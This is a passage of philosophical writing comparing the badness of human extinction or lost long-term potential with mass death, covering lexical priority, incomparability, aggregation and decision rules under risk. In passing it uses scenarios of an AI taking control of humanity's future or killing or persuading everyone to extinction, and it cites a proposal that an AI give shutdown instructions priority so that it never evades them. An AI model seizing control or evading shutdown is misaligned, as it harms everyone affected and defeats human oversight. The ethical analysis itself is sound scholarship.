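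Recovery may also add less achievement than it seems to. The philosopher Thomas Hurka describes a principle on which the first instance of an achievement is the most valuable and repetitions are worth less and less. If the survivors' descendants had to prove the same theorems again, their proofs would restore the knowledge but add little achievement. A planner who counts only deaths and long-term potential would therefore miss some of what a temporary collapse destroys.

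The last column of the table raises a further difficulty about what "humanity" means. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that whether we ought to prevent extinction often depends on what we mean by the word, which depends in turn on what we value about humans. If we value certain intellectual and ethical capacities, artificial minds might carry that value on, but if we want to conserve beings like ourselves, those minds would have to resemble us. Knutzen compares science to a relay race in which earlier runners share in a later victory, but he expects future human beings to carry the baton. If an AI completed physics after taking control, it is not obvious that earlier human scientists would share in that achievement.

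### From different kinds to unranked

Even if humanity has a value that is not welfare, the argument still depends on its fourth step, the claim that losses of different kinds cannot be ranked. This claim is false as stated. Chang calls the respect in which we compare two things a covering consideration, and it may have several very different parts. Talent in philosophy, for example, includes originality and clarity, and a hiring committee can rank many candidates who have these qualities in different proportions. For catastrophes, the covering consideration is how good the world is overall, which can include both people's welfare and humanity's survival.

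Having several values is also compatible with a complete ranking, which either lexical priority or an exact exchange rate would provide.

The conclusion follows only if no single weighting of the two values is correct, and the correct or permissible weightings rank these particular catastrophes differently. Suppose the end of humanity is the only loss in the loss outcome. If it could count for anything from one billion to six billion deaths, as in the earlier example, the catastrophes are unranked. If the range were five to six billion, the loss outcome would be worse at every weight, even though the values would differ in kind just as much. None of the arguments for humanity's special value supplies such a range. Frick explicitly leaves open how weighty his reasons are. That might be because they have no precise weight, but it might equally be because so little is known about what their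 weight is.

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that no weighting of an additional value is plausible. He compares extinction, in which the last generation simply has no successors, with a series of possible futures. The series starts with a future in which every life is barely worth living, and each step makes one more life barely not worth living, until all the lives in the final future are barely not worth living.

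If welfare is all that matters, a future is better than extinction as long as its total welfare is positive. If humanity has extra value, some futures with negative total welfare should also be better than extinction. Fanciullo asks how negative the total can get before extinction is better. If extinction is better as soon as the total turns negative, humanity's value is hardly more than the difference one life makes to the total. If the threshold is lower, he sees no principled reason to set it at one level rather than another.

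To illustrate his case, suppose there will be a trillion future lives, each with welfare of 1 or −1. If half are good and half are bad, total welfare is zero, and replacing a good life with a bad one lowers the total by 2. If humanity's survival is worth 10 billion units, the future is better than extinction as long as fewer than five billion good lives are replaced with bad ones. If survival is worth anything from 10 billion to 100 billion units, futures in which between five billion and 50 billion are replaced are unranked against extinction.

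Fanciullo considers this second possibility, which Parfit calls "imprecise equality". He calls it coherent and admits that it is hard to say whether extinction would be better or worse than a future whose welfare is only just negative. But he thinks it faces the same problem. If the future in which every life is bad is worse than extinction, then at some point in the series the futures change from being unranked against extinction to being worse than it. He sees no good reason to place that point anywhere in particular, except perhaps at the last step, and he finds it implausible that making the last life bad could matter so much.

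This seems too demanding. Someone who values both liberty and safety can rarely say exactly how much of one is worth a given amount of the other, but that is a poor reason to stop valuing either. The boundary might be unknown or vague. Fanciullo's preferred view also avoids the problem only because he describes each life from the start as barely worth living or barely not worth living. If the exchange rate between happiness and suffering is imprecise, as Thornley argues, a view that counts only welfare faces the same question about where a life stops being worth living. Fanciullo does show that anyone who appeals to humanity's special value must say roughly how much it weighs, not just that it is a different kind of value.

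### Whether an outcome has a value of its own

Larry Temkin doubts the assumption, shared by all these weightings, that how good an outcome is depends only on what happens in it. In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), he explores the idea that goodness is essentially comparative, so that what matters about an outcome can depend on the alternative it is compared with.

In the Mere Addition Paradox, A+ differs from A only by the addition of people with good lives, so the inequality in A+ may not count against it when we compare the two. The inequality does seem to count against A+ when we compare it with B, where everyone is equally well off. If the same inequality matters in one comparison but not the other, A+ has no single score that we can use in both.

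Temkin also uses long series of small trade-offs, and we can build one from the war. In the first outcome, four billion people each lose forty years of life. In each later outcome, ten times as many people each lose half as much, which seems worse than the outcome before. After twenty steps, each person loses about twenty minutes, and the number of people is 4 followed by 29 zeros. Many of us would say that the original four billion deaths are worse than this last outcome. If all these judgments are correct, the outcomes form a loop in which each is worse than the one before and the first is worse than the last.

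A loop is a different problem from a pair of unranked outcomes. In a loop, every pair we have compared is ranked, but no set of numbers can fit all the rankings. When two outcomes are unranked, the other comparisons can still be transitive. Someone who accepts unranked outcomes can avoid the loop by saying that, at some step in the middle, the new outcome is unranked against the previous one rather than worse than it.

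Critics of longtermism can draw on both Chang and Temkin. Suppose one programme would certainly lift hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty, while another has a 0.1% chance of preventing an extinction that would rule out a trillion future lives. The second programme's expected benefit is a billion lives. If the two programmes are on a par in Chang's sense, that figure does not make the second one better. If goodness is essentially comparative in Temkin's sense, the value of relieving poverty may change once extinction is among the alternatives. But a critic who appeals to parity has to defend it for this particular pair, and the programmes might not remain on a par if the chance rose to 10% or the future were a thousand times larger.

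### Survey answers to Parfit's question

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put Parfit's question to 2,507 people, who were British students and members of the general public in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants thought humanity should prevent its own extinction. But, as Parfit had expected, they did not generally find extinction uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover.

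More people found extinction uniquely bad when it involved less direct harm, or when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences. Schubert and colleagues conclude that an important reason people don't usually find extinction uniquely bad is that they focus on the immediate death and suffering. Participants also found extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future.

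These results are evidence against the idea that ordinary people firmly believe future lives count for nothing. If they did, describing a better future should not have changed their answers. The results also suggest that some first answers reflect what people happened to be thinking about, so those answers are weak evidence for any exchange rate.

They provide almost no evidence about whether deaths and lost potential can be compared, because asking which of two differences is greater assumes that the differences can be compared. To look for unranked outcomes, researchers would have to describe the war and loss outcomes, let people answer that neither is worse, and then change the death toll. Someone who gave that answer for both four billion deaths and three billion would show the pattern that the small-improvement argument describes. The researchers would still have to ask whether she thought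 there was no ranking or only that she did not know it.

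## Views that rank the losses without a common unit

Several views hold that no number of deaths is exactly as bad as the loss of humanity's future, but still rank one catastrophe as worse. People who find the war outcome and the loss outcome unranked, by contrast, think neither is worse. Some of the views that keep a ranking treat one loss as worse than the other whatever the amounts. Others limit whose claims we may add together, or hold that the absence of future people is no loss.

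### Priority for humanity's potential

Someone who gives humanity's long-term potential strict lexical priority considers deaths only when comparing outcomes that are equal in that potential. She would judge the loss of that potential to be worse than even a war that killed everyone except the few people needed for a recovery.

Bostrom's maxipok rule comes closest to lexical priority in practice. It tells people acting from impartial concern to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids an existential catastrophe. The war outcome is OK because civilization recovers. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb and did not claim lexical priority. He argued that because the future is so large, reducing existential risk has enough expected value to come before everything else for someone who adds up everyone's welfare and is neutral about risk. Deaths have a finite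 weight in that calculation, but a planner who follows the rule strictly will act as if they had none.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that the rule can fail even for people who care most about the far future. In its main example, small terrorist groups will soon be able to kill everyone with bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also make civilization 5% less valuable at all later times. If a surviving civilization is worth 100 without the world government, it is worth 95 with it. We can then split the government's effect into two parts:

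- The change in the probability of survival, multiplied by the original value of the future, is 0.01 × 100 = 1.
- The new probability of survival, multiplied by the change in the future's value, is 1 × (−5) = −5.

The world government makes the future worse by 4 in expectation, yet maxipok recommends it.

The rule would be safe to follow if every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, and nothing we did could produce a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, identify this as the rule's hidden assumption. Bostrom has suggested that any sufficiently good civilization might drift towards the best one. But a dictator whom nobody could remove might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Groups with different values might also divide the future's resources among themselves, and the result could easily be middling.

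Strict lexical priority avoids the world-government objection if it applies to the expected amount of potential, because the world government reduces that amount and a lexical theorist would therefore reject it. The view instead runs into difficulties with small probabilities.

### Small probabilities and continuity

A lexical theorist can describe each option with two numbers, the expected share of humanity's potential that it saves and the expected number of lives. Consider two programmes:

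| Programme | Share of potential saved | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the war outcome for certain | 0 | 4 billion |
| Lower the probability of the loss outcome by one in a trillion | 0.000000000001 | 0 |

The second programme wins because it scores higher on potential, so the lives are never compared. On a scale with a fixed exchange rate, it would win only if the loss outcome counted as more than 4 billion trillion deaths. The lexical theorist must choose it at any probability above zero, which is the failure of continuity described earlier.

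Giving absolute priority to people now alive instead has an equally extreme result. We would have to reject a policy that was certain to secure humanity's future if it raised one living person's risk of death by one in a trillion and brought the living no compensating benefit.

Almost every choice changes the probability of extinction very slightly, so two options hardly ever tie exactly in how they affect humanity's potential. Under a theory that strictly puts that potential first, the number of deaths would therefore almost never affect the decision. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that cases of risk threaten to make lexical theories irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical.

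Losing the future can be ranked as worse than any present-day war without lexical priority. At most eight billion people can die in such a war, so it is enough to treat losing the future as equivalent to ten billion deaths. At that exchange rate, lowering the probability of losing the future by one in a trillion does as much good as preventing a hundredth of a death. Lexical priority makes a difference only when deaths accumulate over many generations or when probabilities are small, and it is least believable when probabilities are small.

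*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) argues that defenders of absolute priorities can answer such objections with orthodox expected utility theory. One way is to let the badness of deaths approach a ceiling. Suppose the loss outcome counts as 1 and *N* deaths count as 0.5 × *N* / (*N* + 4 billion). Four billion deaths then count as 0.25, and no number of deaths reaches 0.5. If the loss outcome is certain, it is worse than any number of deaths, but a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is less bad than a single death. The drawback is that each death matters less as the toll rises, so after four billion deaths, the next counts only a quarter as much as the first. This approach also puts both losses back on one scale, though without a fixed exchange rate.

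A defender of lexical priority might instead accept continuity for outcomes that differ only a little, such as ten deaths and twenty, but deny it for outcomes as far apart as ten deaths and the end of humanity. Rabinowicz and Arrhenius show in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* that accepting a strengthened version of continuity for small differences leads to accepting risks of huge losses. They suggest that it may be a mistake to accept continuity even for small differences, because doing so gives rise to a sorites, like the argument that one more pound never makes anyone rich.

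### Thresholds

Some versions of lexical priority apply only above a certain amount. The philosopher Simon Knutsson describes a weak form in which some large amount of a bad thing outweighs any amount of a good thing. A similar view about catastrophes might be that losing at least half of humanity's potential is worse than any number of deaths, while smaller losses trade against deaths at a finite rate. Increasing the loss from 49.99% to 50% would then be worse than four billion deaths.

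Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that lexical theories of caution face this kind of result unless they permit cycles of choice or lead to paralysis. A threshold for amounts also doesn't address small probabilities, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing half the future would still outweigh the war.

We could instead ignore any change in risk below, say, one in a million. The programme that lowers extinction risk by one in a trillion would then no longer beat the one that saves four billion people. But suppose two projects each save a few lives and each add 0.6 in a million to the risk of extinction. Each is permissible alone, though together they add 1.2 in a million, which no number of lives could justify. A planner could therefore get almost any project approved by dividing it into small enough parts. She could also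 divide one risk into several routes to extinction and ignore each one. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls such problems "threshold manipulation" and "partition sensitivity".

*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that lexical theories can still guide risky choices satisfactorily. A limit on risk may well be a sensible rule for an agency, but it is a poor account of which outcomes are worse. If the limit were one in a million, a risk of 1.1 in a million would outweigh four billion deaths, while a risk of 0.9 in a million would be given no weight.

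Lexical priority is easier to defend as a design choice. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose that an AI system give a shutdown instruction lexical priority over its other tasks, so that no gain on those tasks could justify evading it.

### Priority for people now alive

People who give priority to the living still have strong reason to prevent extinction, because an AI system that killed everyone, for example, would take eight billion lives. They neglect only threats that spare the living, as the loss outcome does.

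Even so, the strict version is hard to act on. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) puts the risk of driving in the United States at roughly one fatal injury per ten million trips. Under the strict version, if nobody now alive stood to benefit, a scientist would not be permitted to drive to her laboratory to prevent the end of births, however sure she was of succeeding, because the trip might kill someone.

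Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, examines the weaker claim that a guaranteed benefit to everyone now alive is never worse than a chance of at most one in a thousand of a better long-term future. Critics need a claim like this to reject longtermism without examining how many people will live or how much we can help them.

Many of these critics would also favour present people when no risk is involved. In one hypothetical outcome, eight billion present people have welfare 60 and a trillion later people have welfare 40. In the alternative, the present people have 40 and two trillion different later people have 60. The alternative has more total welfare, a higher average and less inequality as measured by variance. Anyone who denies that it is better must hold that something else matters. They would most naturally reply that the first outcome is better for everyone now alive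 and worse for nobody, since the later people in the alternative would otherwise never exist. That reply depends on the idea that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, which Bykvist's case of the happy and unhappy populations already made hard to accept.

### Limits on adding up claims

A driverless train is about to kill an unconscious man on the track. A bystander can stop it, but doing so will make the passengers late. Most people think she must stop it no matter how many passengers there are. A common explanation is that no passenger has a complaint remotely as serious as the man's, and that adding up minor complaints ignores that no single person suffers the total.

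Numbers still seem to matter when the harms are closer in size. Most of us would save ten people from quadriplegia before saving one from death. Alex Voorhoeve's Aggregate Relevant Claims view accommodates both judgments:

1. Each person whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help, and her claim is stronger the more she stands to lose.
2. Claims compete when we cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
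4. We should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

*On Limited Aggregation* adds that a person's claim is also stronger the worse off she would be without help. In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017), a claim's relevance depends on whether we could sympathize with the person's wish to put it before the strongest competing claim.

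This view can reverse an earlier verdict. Under critical-range utilitarianism, an AI takeover that lowered a trillion later lives from 40 units to 39 was more than six times as bad as the war's four billion deaths. If those later people have claims like anyone else's, each has a claim against losing one unit, while each victim of the war has a claim against losing 40. A loss of one unit may well be irrelevant beside a death, in which case we should prevent the war. If each later person would lose 20 units instead, those losses would probably be relevant, and we should prevent the takeover.

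*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) extends this reasoning to risk. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. Or he can fund AI security research that lowers the risk of a fatal catastrophe in a country of 100 million people from one in a million to one in two million. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, but Curran argues that Arthur should save the ten patients.

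If we consider each person's prospects, a patient can avoid almost certain death, while a member of the population improves their chance of survival by only one in two million. Curran compares this to a man who sees a child choking across a dangerous road. The man cannot justifiably refuse to help because of a tiny risk that a car will kill him, so his claim to avoid that risk is irrelevant beside the child's claim to be helped.

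We might instead consider who will actually die. If the 100 million risks were independent, about 50 more people would die without the research, and each would have as strong a claim as a patient. But the AI catastrophe will kill either everyone in the country or nobody. Funding the research will almost certainly save no one, so Arthur cannot justify letting the ten die by citing 50 others he expects to save.

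This argument applies to future people because we can seldom change the far future with much confidence, not because they are unborn. Curran allows exceptions, such as money left in trust. The argument concerns what we ought to do, so someone could accept it and still think that losing humanity's future would be worse than the war.

Francis rejects the conclusion in a similar case, where we can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-ten-thousand risk that eight million New Yorkers will all die. The argument begins with a lottery that is sure to kill 800 of the eight million. We should surely prevent those deaths rather than save one named Californian, although each New Yorker's risk is only one in ten thousand, so the New Yorkers' claims must be relevant. Francis adds that the relevance of one person's claim cannot depend on whether helping her also helps others, because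 we should assess each person's claim separately. The claims must then remain relevant when the same risk threatens everyone at once, and we should protect the New Yorkers, which saves 800 lives in expectation.

Curran would have to reject Francis's requirement, since her view treats a risk differently when it falls on everybody together. Francis's alternative also has a drawback, because it can favour preventing enough migraines over saving one person whom a lottery will pick from a large population. Curran suspects that no moral theory can both protect the man on the track and permit work on catastrophic risks.

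Relevance also prevents Voorhoeve's view from consistently ranking losses from best to worst, even without risk. Suppose a million broken fingers outweigh a thousand lost hands, and a thousand lost hands outweigh one death, but broken fingers are irrelevant beside a death. We should then prevent the broken fingers rather than the lost hands, the lost hands rather than the death, and the death rather than the broken fingers. The view can decide each pair, but these decisions form a cycle, so no single ranking fits them all. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve has not solved the problems this cycle creates.

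### Equivalence and further-loss views

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On an *equivalence view*, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths the process involves. On a *further-loss view*, humanity's absence afterwards is also bad. *Pro-extinctionists* usually agree that killing people is terrible but think the state afterwards is better than humanity's continued existence.

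Torres applies these views to scenarios involving an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In one, it uses good arguments and no coercion to persuade everyone to stop having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. In another, it kills everyone instantly and painlessly.

| Case | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view |
|---|---|---|---|
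| The step from a 99% war to a 100% war | 80 million more deaths | 80 million more deaths and the loss of the future | 80 million more deaths, but a better state afterwards |
| AI persuades everyone to stop having children | Not bad | Very bad | Better than continuing |
| AI kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Bad if death harms the person who dies | Very bad, even if death harms nobody | Usually a terrible way to reach a better state |

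An equivalence view does not need an exchange rate between deaths and lost potential, because lost potential has no weight on this view. It therefore does not violate continuity, and a one-in-a-trillion risk of death can count as a trillionth of a death. But it also implies that preventing a freely chosen extinction would not justify even this risk. Equivalence theorists can accept this implication more easily than people who give the living lexical priority, because equivalence theorists see nothing bad in such an extinction.

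The war outcome is not automatically worse than the end of births on this view. Torres notes that people who know the world is ending may feel a despair that other catastrophes do not cause. If the end of births harmed the living as much as the war would, as in the earlier example based on Scheffler's argument, an equivalence theorist would call the two equally bad.

Further-loss views can differ greatly about how much extinction adds to the badness of the deaths. In Torres's diagram, badness rises with the death toll and then jumps when everyone is dead, and the jump can be anywhere from a few inches to miles high. Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage thought the absence of future generations was by far the worst thing about extinction. Someone else could consider that loss a modest addition to the deaths, give it lexical priority over them, or regard the two as unranked.

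Torres favours an equivalence view with some qualifications, and has some sympathy for both rival views. In one version of the loss outcome, AI takes control but people continue to be born. This version falls outside all three categories because humanity does not die out. An equivalence theorist can still object to the suffering of people born under AI rule. If those people's lives went well, she would need some other reason to regret that humanity had lost control of its future.

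## What goes wrong when unranked outcomes meet risk and repeated choice

Governments usually fund programmes that change the odds of catastrophe, and later governments revise those programmes. Leaving the war outcome and the loss outcome unranked avoids lexical priority's problem with small probabilities, but it creates two others. Rules for judging gambles that look obvious when every outcome is ranked contradict each other when some are not. A series of choices, each of them defensible, can also lose lives for no benefit. Some philosophers conclude from these problems that the ranking must be complete.

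### Two boxes and a dollar

In *Take the sugar*, Caspar Hare (2010) imagines that you have no preference between two items, A and B, even when one comes with a small bonus. A coin toss decides which of two opaque boxes holds A and which holds B. A dollar is then added to the right-hand box, and you may take either box home. Taking the box with the dollar is obviously permissible, but Hare asks whether it is required.

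A government could face the same puzzle. Suppose it can afford only one of two programmes, Left and Right. Each would prevent a different one of the two catastrophes, and each is equally likely to prevent either. Right would also save 1,000 people from an unrelated flood.

| Programme | What happens on heads | What happens on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left | War outcome | Loss outcome |
| Right | Loss outcome, but 1,000 people saved from the flood | War outcome, but 1,000 people saved from the flood |

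Given the odds, Right is the better choice, because both programmes leave an even chance of each catastrophe and Right also saves 1,000 people. Yet if the government knew how the coin had landed, it would not prefer the result of Right. It would be comparing the war outcome with the loss outcome, and by the small-improvement argument 1,000 lives are too few to rank them.

Hare finds arguments on both sides but leans towards requiring the bonus. Under his theory, prospectism, an option is permissible only if it has the highest expected value on at least one consistent way of filling in the missing preferences. Suppose each way of filling them in is an exchange rate from the earlier range, which equates the loss outcome with between one billion and six billion deaths. Expected deaths under Left are then 2.5 billion at the lowest rate and five billion at the highest. Under Right they are 1,000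 lower at every rate, so the government may not choose Left.

Ralf Bader reaches the same verdict from a weaker principle. His *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) argues that we should compare gambles by stochastic dominance even when some of their outcomes are not comparable. One gamble *stochastically dominates* another if, for every possible outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance. Right dominates Left. For example, Right gives an even chance of something at least as good as the war outcome with 1,000 people saved, and Left gives no chance of that.

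### Judging state by state

The case for permitting Left is based on what the government would think if it knew everything. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which says that an action is permissible if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. Left meets this condition whether the coin lands heads or tails.

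One of Hare's arguments for taking the dollar is that it gives you a reason to choose the right-hand box, and you have no reason to choose the left. Bales and colleagues reply with a case where adding up reasons like this gives a badly wrong answer. Your house has burnt down, and a charity offers you two boxes. A coin toss decides which box holds a voucher for a suit shop and which holds one for casual clothes. The charity adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to both. On heads, the left-hand box holds the casual voucher and a suit, which you would much rather have than anything else on offer. The boxes give the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right-hand one has a dollar, so Hare's reasoning favours it, but you should clearly take the left-hand one.

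This shows that we can't always value the parts of an outcome separately. It is not an objection to stochastic dominance, which compares whole outcomes. Nothing in the right-hand box is as good as the casual voucher with a suit, so the right-hand box does not dominate.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that we can't always adopt an attitude just because we know we would have it with full information. Suppose two gambles are alike except that one pays a bonus if a fair coin lands heads and the other pays the same bonus if it lands tails. You know you will prefer one of them once you see the coin, but you should be indifferent now. Anyone who wants to defer to the informed attitude only when it is "no preference" has to explain why that attitude is special.

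Francis and Gustafsson show that the state-by-state view leads to a circular ranking if we strengthen it by adding that an option is better when it does better in some state and no worse in any. Bales and colleagues find a principle of this kind plausible, though they don't rely on it. The table adapts Francis and Gustafsson's example to catastrophes. The three states are equally likely, and the smaller war kills 1,000 fewer people than the war outcome.

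| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Smaller war | Loss outcome | War outcome |
| Second | War outcome | Smaller war | Loss outcome |
| Third | Loss outcome | War outcome | Smaller war |

The first plan does better than the second in state 1, and their results in the other two states are unranked, so the strengthened rule ranks the first plan above the second. For the same reason, it ranks the second above the third and the third above the first. All three plans give a one-in-three chance of each result, so it is hard to believe that any of them is better than another.

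Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for taking the bonus. They begin with easy comparisons. A war that kills everyone is worse than both the war outcome and the loss outcome, since it kills more people than either and leaves no potential. If a fair coin will decide between the war that kills everyone and one of the other two outcomes, you should not care which side brings which.

They then prove that this kind of indifference is transitive. Suppose a gamble has three equally likely states with the results X, Z, Y. Swapping X and Y gives Y, Z, X. Swapping Y and Z then gives Z, Y, X, and swapping X and Y again gives Z, X, Y. Each step swaps two results between which you are indifferent in this way and leaves the third alone. The first and last gambles both have Y in the third state and differ only in a swap of X and Z, so you must be indifferent to that swap too. If X is the war outcome,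 Z the loss outcome and Y the war that kills everyone, you should not care which side of the coin brings the war outcome and which brings the loss outcome. Right is Left with its two results swapped and 1,000 people saved in each.

The proof needs transitivity and the *sure-thing principle*, which lets us ignore any state in which two gambles have the same result. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody thinks that people who judge state by state should give up transitivity. They care which result goes with which state, because that determines how the options compare in the actual world.

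Doody also has a case that is awkward for the odds-based view. Two boxes hold two holidays that you can't rank, and one box also has a $20 bonus. You can pay $2.50 to make sure of the box with the bonus, or roll a die that gives you a five-in-six chance of getting that box free and otherwise gets you the other one. Rolling the die never leaves you with something worse than you would have had by paying, and it will probably get you the same box without the $2.50 charge. But both options give the same chances of the two holidays, and paying is worth $17.50 on average against about $16.67 for the die, so the odds-based view favours paying. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody defends prospectism against simpler objections of this sort, then argues that it has a worse problem.

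The odds-based view seems to survive this. If you lose the die roll, you lose $17.50 and get the other holiday. The lost money goes unnoticed only because the holidays are swapped at the same time.

### The marbles and matchsticks puzzle

Choosing by the odds does not settle every case. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) describes Mira, who owns five marbles and five matchsticks and loves them for quite different reasons. We offer her a coin toss. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She does not prefer either result to what she has now, or what she has now to either result, but she isn't indifferent between what she has and either result.

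On average she would gain one matchstick and one marble, since half of 4 plus half of −2 is 1. Mira values each extra marble or matchstick as much as the last, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk. Four principles bear on whether she should play:

- *Expectationalism*: if she prefers some bundle to what she has, she should also prefer a gamble with that bundle as its average.
- *Negative Dominance*: she should prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some prize in the first to some prize in the second.
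- *Unidimensional Expectations*: if the prizes in a gamble differ only in matchsticks, or only in marbles, she should be indifferent between the gamble and its average.
- *Independence*, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions: mixing the same gamble into two others at the same odds should not change how she ranks them.

Expectationalism requires Mira to prefer the game, because she would gladly accept its average result, a free marble and a free matchstick. But Negative Dominance forbids that preference, because she prefers neither prize to what she has. Lederman's first thought was to give up Expectationalism. The average doesn't show that Mira will gain one thing only by losing the other. A game that gave her four of each on heads and took two of each on tails would have the same average, but would be a much easier choice.

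But the last two principles together lead to the same result, and those two are harder to give up. In the derivation, a fair four-sided die decides the prize, and each pair shows the change in matchsticks followed by the change in marbles.

| Die | Original game | Improved game |
|---|---|---|
| One | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Two | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) |
| Three | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Four | (0, −4) | (4, −4) |

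1. By Unidimensional Expectations, an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks is exactly as good for Mira as what she has. So is an even chance of winning or losing four marbles.
2. The original game is an even chance of playing one or the other of those. By Independence, it too is exactly as good as what she has.
3. The improved game adds four marbles to one prize and four matchsticks to another. Mira should prefer it to the original game, and therefore to what she has.
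4. In the improved game, (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in matchsticks. By Unidimensional Expectations, an even chance of the two is exactly as good as (−2, 4).
5. Similarly, (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in marbles, and an even chance of them is exactly as good as (4, −2).
6. By Independence, the improved game is exactly as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2), which is the coin toss we offered her.
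7. So Mira should prefer the coin toss to what she has, and Negative Dominance is false.

We can replace matchsticks with present lives, in units of 250 million, and marbles with humanity's long-term potential, in units of 10%. Suppose that on the present course a war will kill two billion people and humanity will lose half its potential. As before, losing all of humanity's potential counts as anything from one billion to six billion deaths. A government can launch a project whose effect depends on something nobody knows.

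| Result of the project | Lives saved | Potential saved | Net gain in lives at the lowest rate | Net gain in lives at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 billion | −20% | 800 million | −200 million |
| Tails | −500 million | 40% | −100 million | 1.9 billion |
| Average | 250 million | 10% | 350 million | 850 million |

Each result is better than the present course at one end of the range and worse at the other, so neither result is better overall. Negative Dominance therefore implies that the project isn't better than the present course, while Unidimensional Expectations and Independence imply that it is.

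One might object that lives and potential need not be valued in this steady way, or that potential does not come in units at all. Lederman's more technical paper on the problem, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), extends the result to dimensions that we can't represent with numbers.

### Which principle to give up

People who judge state by state accept that Mira may keep what she has. But Lederman shows that their view goes wrong even when a gamble concerns only matchsticks. The best-developed theory of this kind is deferentialism, which Hare presented and then rejected. It can use a different exchange rate in each state, so it can give matchsticks very little weight in the state where Mira wins and a lot in the state where she loses. It then permits her to refuse an even chance of winning 100 matchsticks or losing one.

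Another option is to keep Independence and reject Negative Dominance. This is natural for anyone who uses a range of exchange rates and calls one gamble better than another if its expected value is higher at every rate. The government's project passes this test. Lederman worries that Mira must then care about a feature of the whole game that does not come from the merits of its prizes. He offers an explanation to those who, like Broome, think that "better" is vague. The game may be definitely better for Mira even though neither prize is definitely better. But someone who thinks the prizes are truly unranked cannot use this explanation.

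Francis and Gustafsson think Negative Dominance is the principle that gives too much weight to overall rankings. Suppose a job's ordinary package pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The employer also offers a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with five days. You may not prefer the ordinary package to either result of the toss, yet you would presumably prefer it to the toss itself, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Your reasons are the money and the holidays, and both favour the ordinary package on average.

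This is persuasive, but it is Mira's game in reverse, so anyone who strongly feels that she may refuse will resist it. They can adopt a worked-out theory that rejects Independence but keeps stochastic dominance, and that values a gamble at its average whenever all its prizes are ranked against each other. Lederman proves that this theory is consistent with Negative Dominance, but he wants to know why Independence should fail. The usual reason for rejecting it is that people may reasonably dislike risk, but this does not apply to Mira, who does not dislike risk.

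### The dominance argument against incompleteness

Negative Dominance is also a premise in an argument for completeness. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) make this argument in *Share the Sugar*, since retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, by considering gambles that affect several people. Their other main premise, *Personal Good*, applies when each person has the same chance of existing in the two gambles being compared. If one gamble stochastically dominates the other for at least one person, and gives everyone else chances at least as good, then it is better overall.

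They add three background assumptions. *Richness* guarantees that the outcomes and gambles in the examples are among the things being compared. *Incomparability Transmission* means that if two lives are incomparable for the person who would live them, then two outcomes that differ only in which of these lives one person gets are also incomparable. *Small Improvements* means that if an outcome is unranked against two others, we can make somebody in it slightly better or worse off and leave it unranked against both.

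Now suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and that a coin decides the lives of two people.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | First person an artist, second a banker | First person a banker, second an artist |
| Shared | Both artists, the first slightly better off | Both bankers |

Each person has an even chance of each career in both gambles, and the first person's life as an artist is slightly better in the shared gamble. Personal Good therefore implies that the shared gamble is better. But neither of its results is better than either result of the mixed gamble, so Negative Dominance implies that it is not better. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that, if their premises are true, no two lives are incomparable.

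The argument also works against a neutral range if never existing replaces the banker's life. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 50. In the mixed gamble, exactly one of two possible people will exist, with welfare 40. In the shared gamble, heads brings both into existence, one at 41 and one at 40, and tails brings neither. At a critical level *c*, the mixed gamble is worth 40 − *c* and the shared gamble averages 40.5 − *c*. The shared gamble is better at every critical level in the range, although neither of its outcomes is better than a single life at 40. A critical-range utilitarian who compares gambles by their expected totals must therefore reject Negative Dominance.

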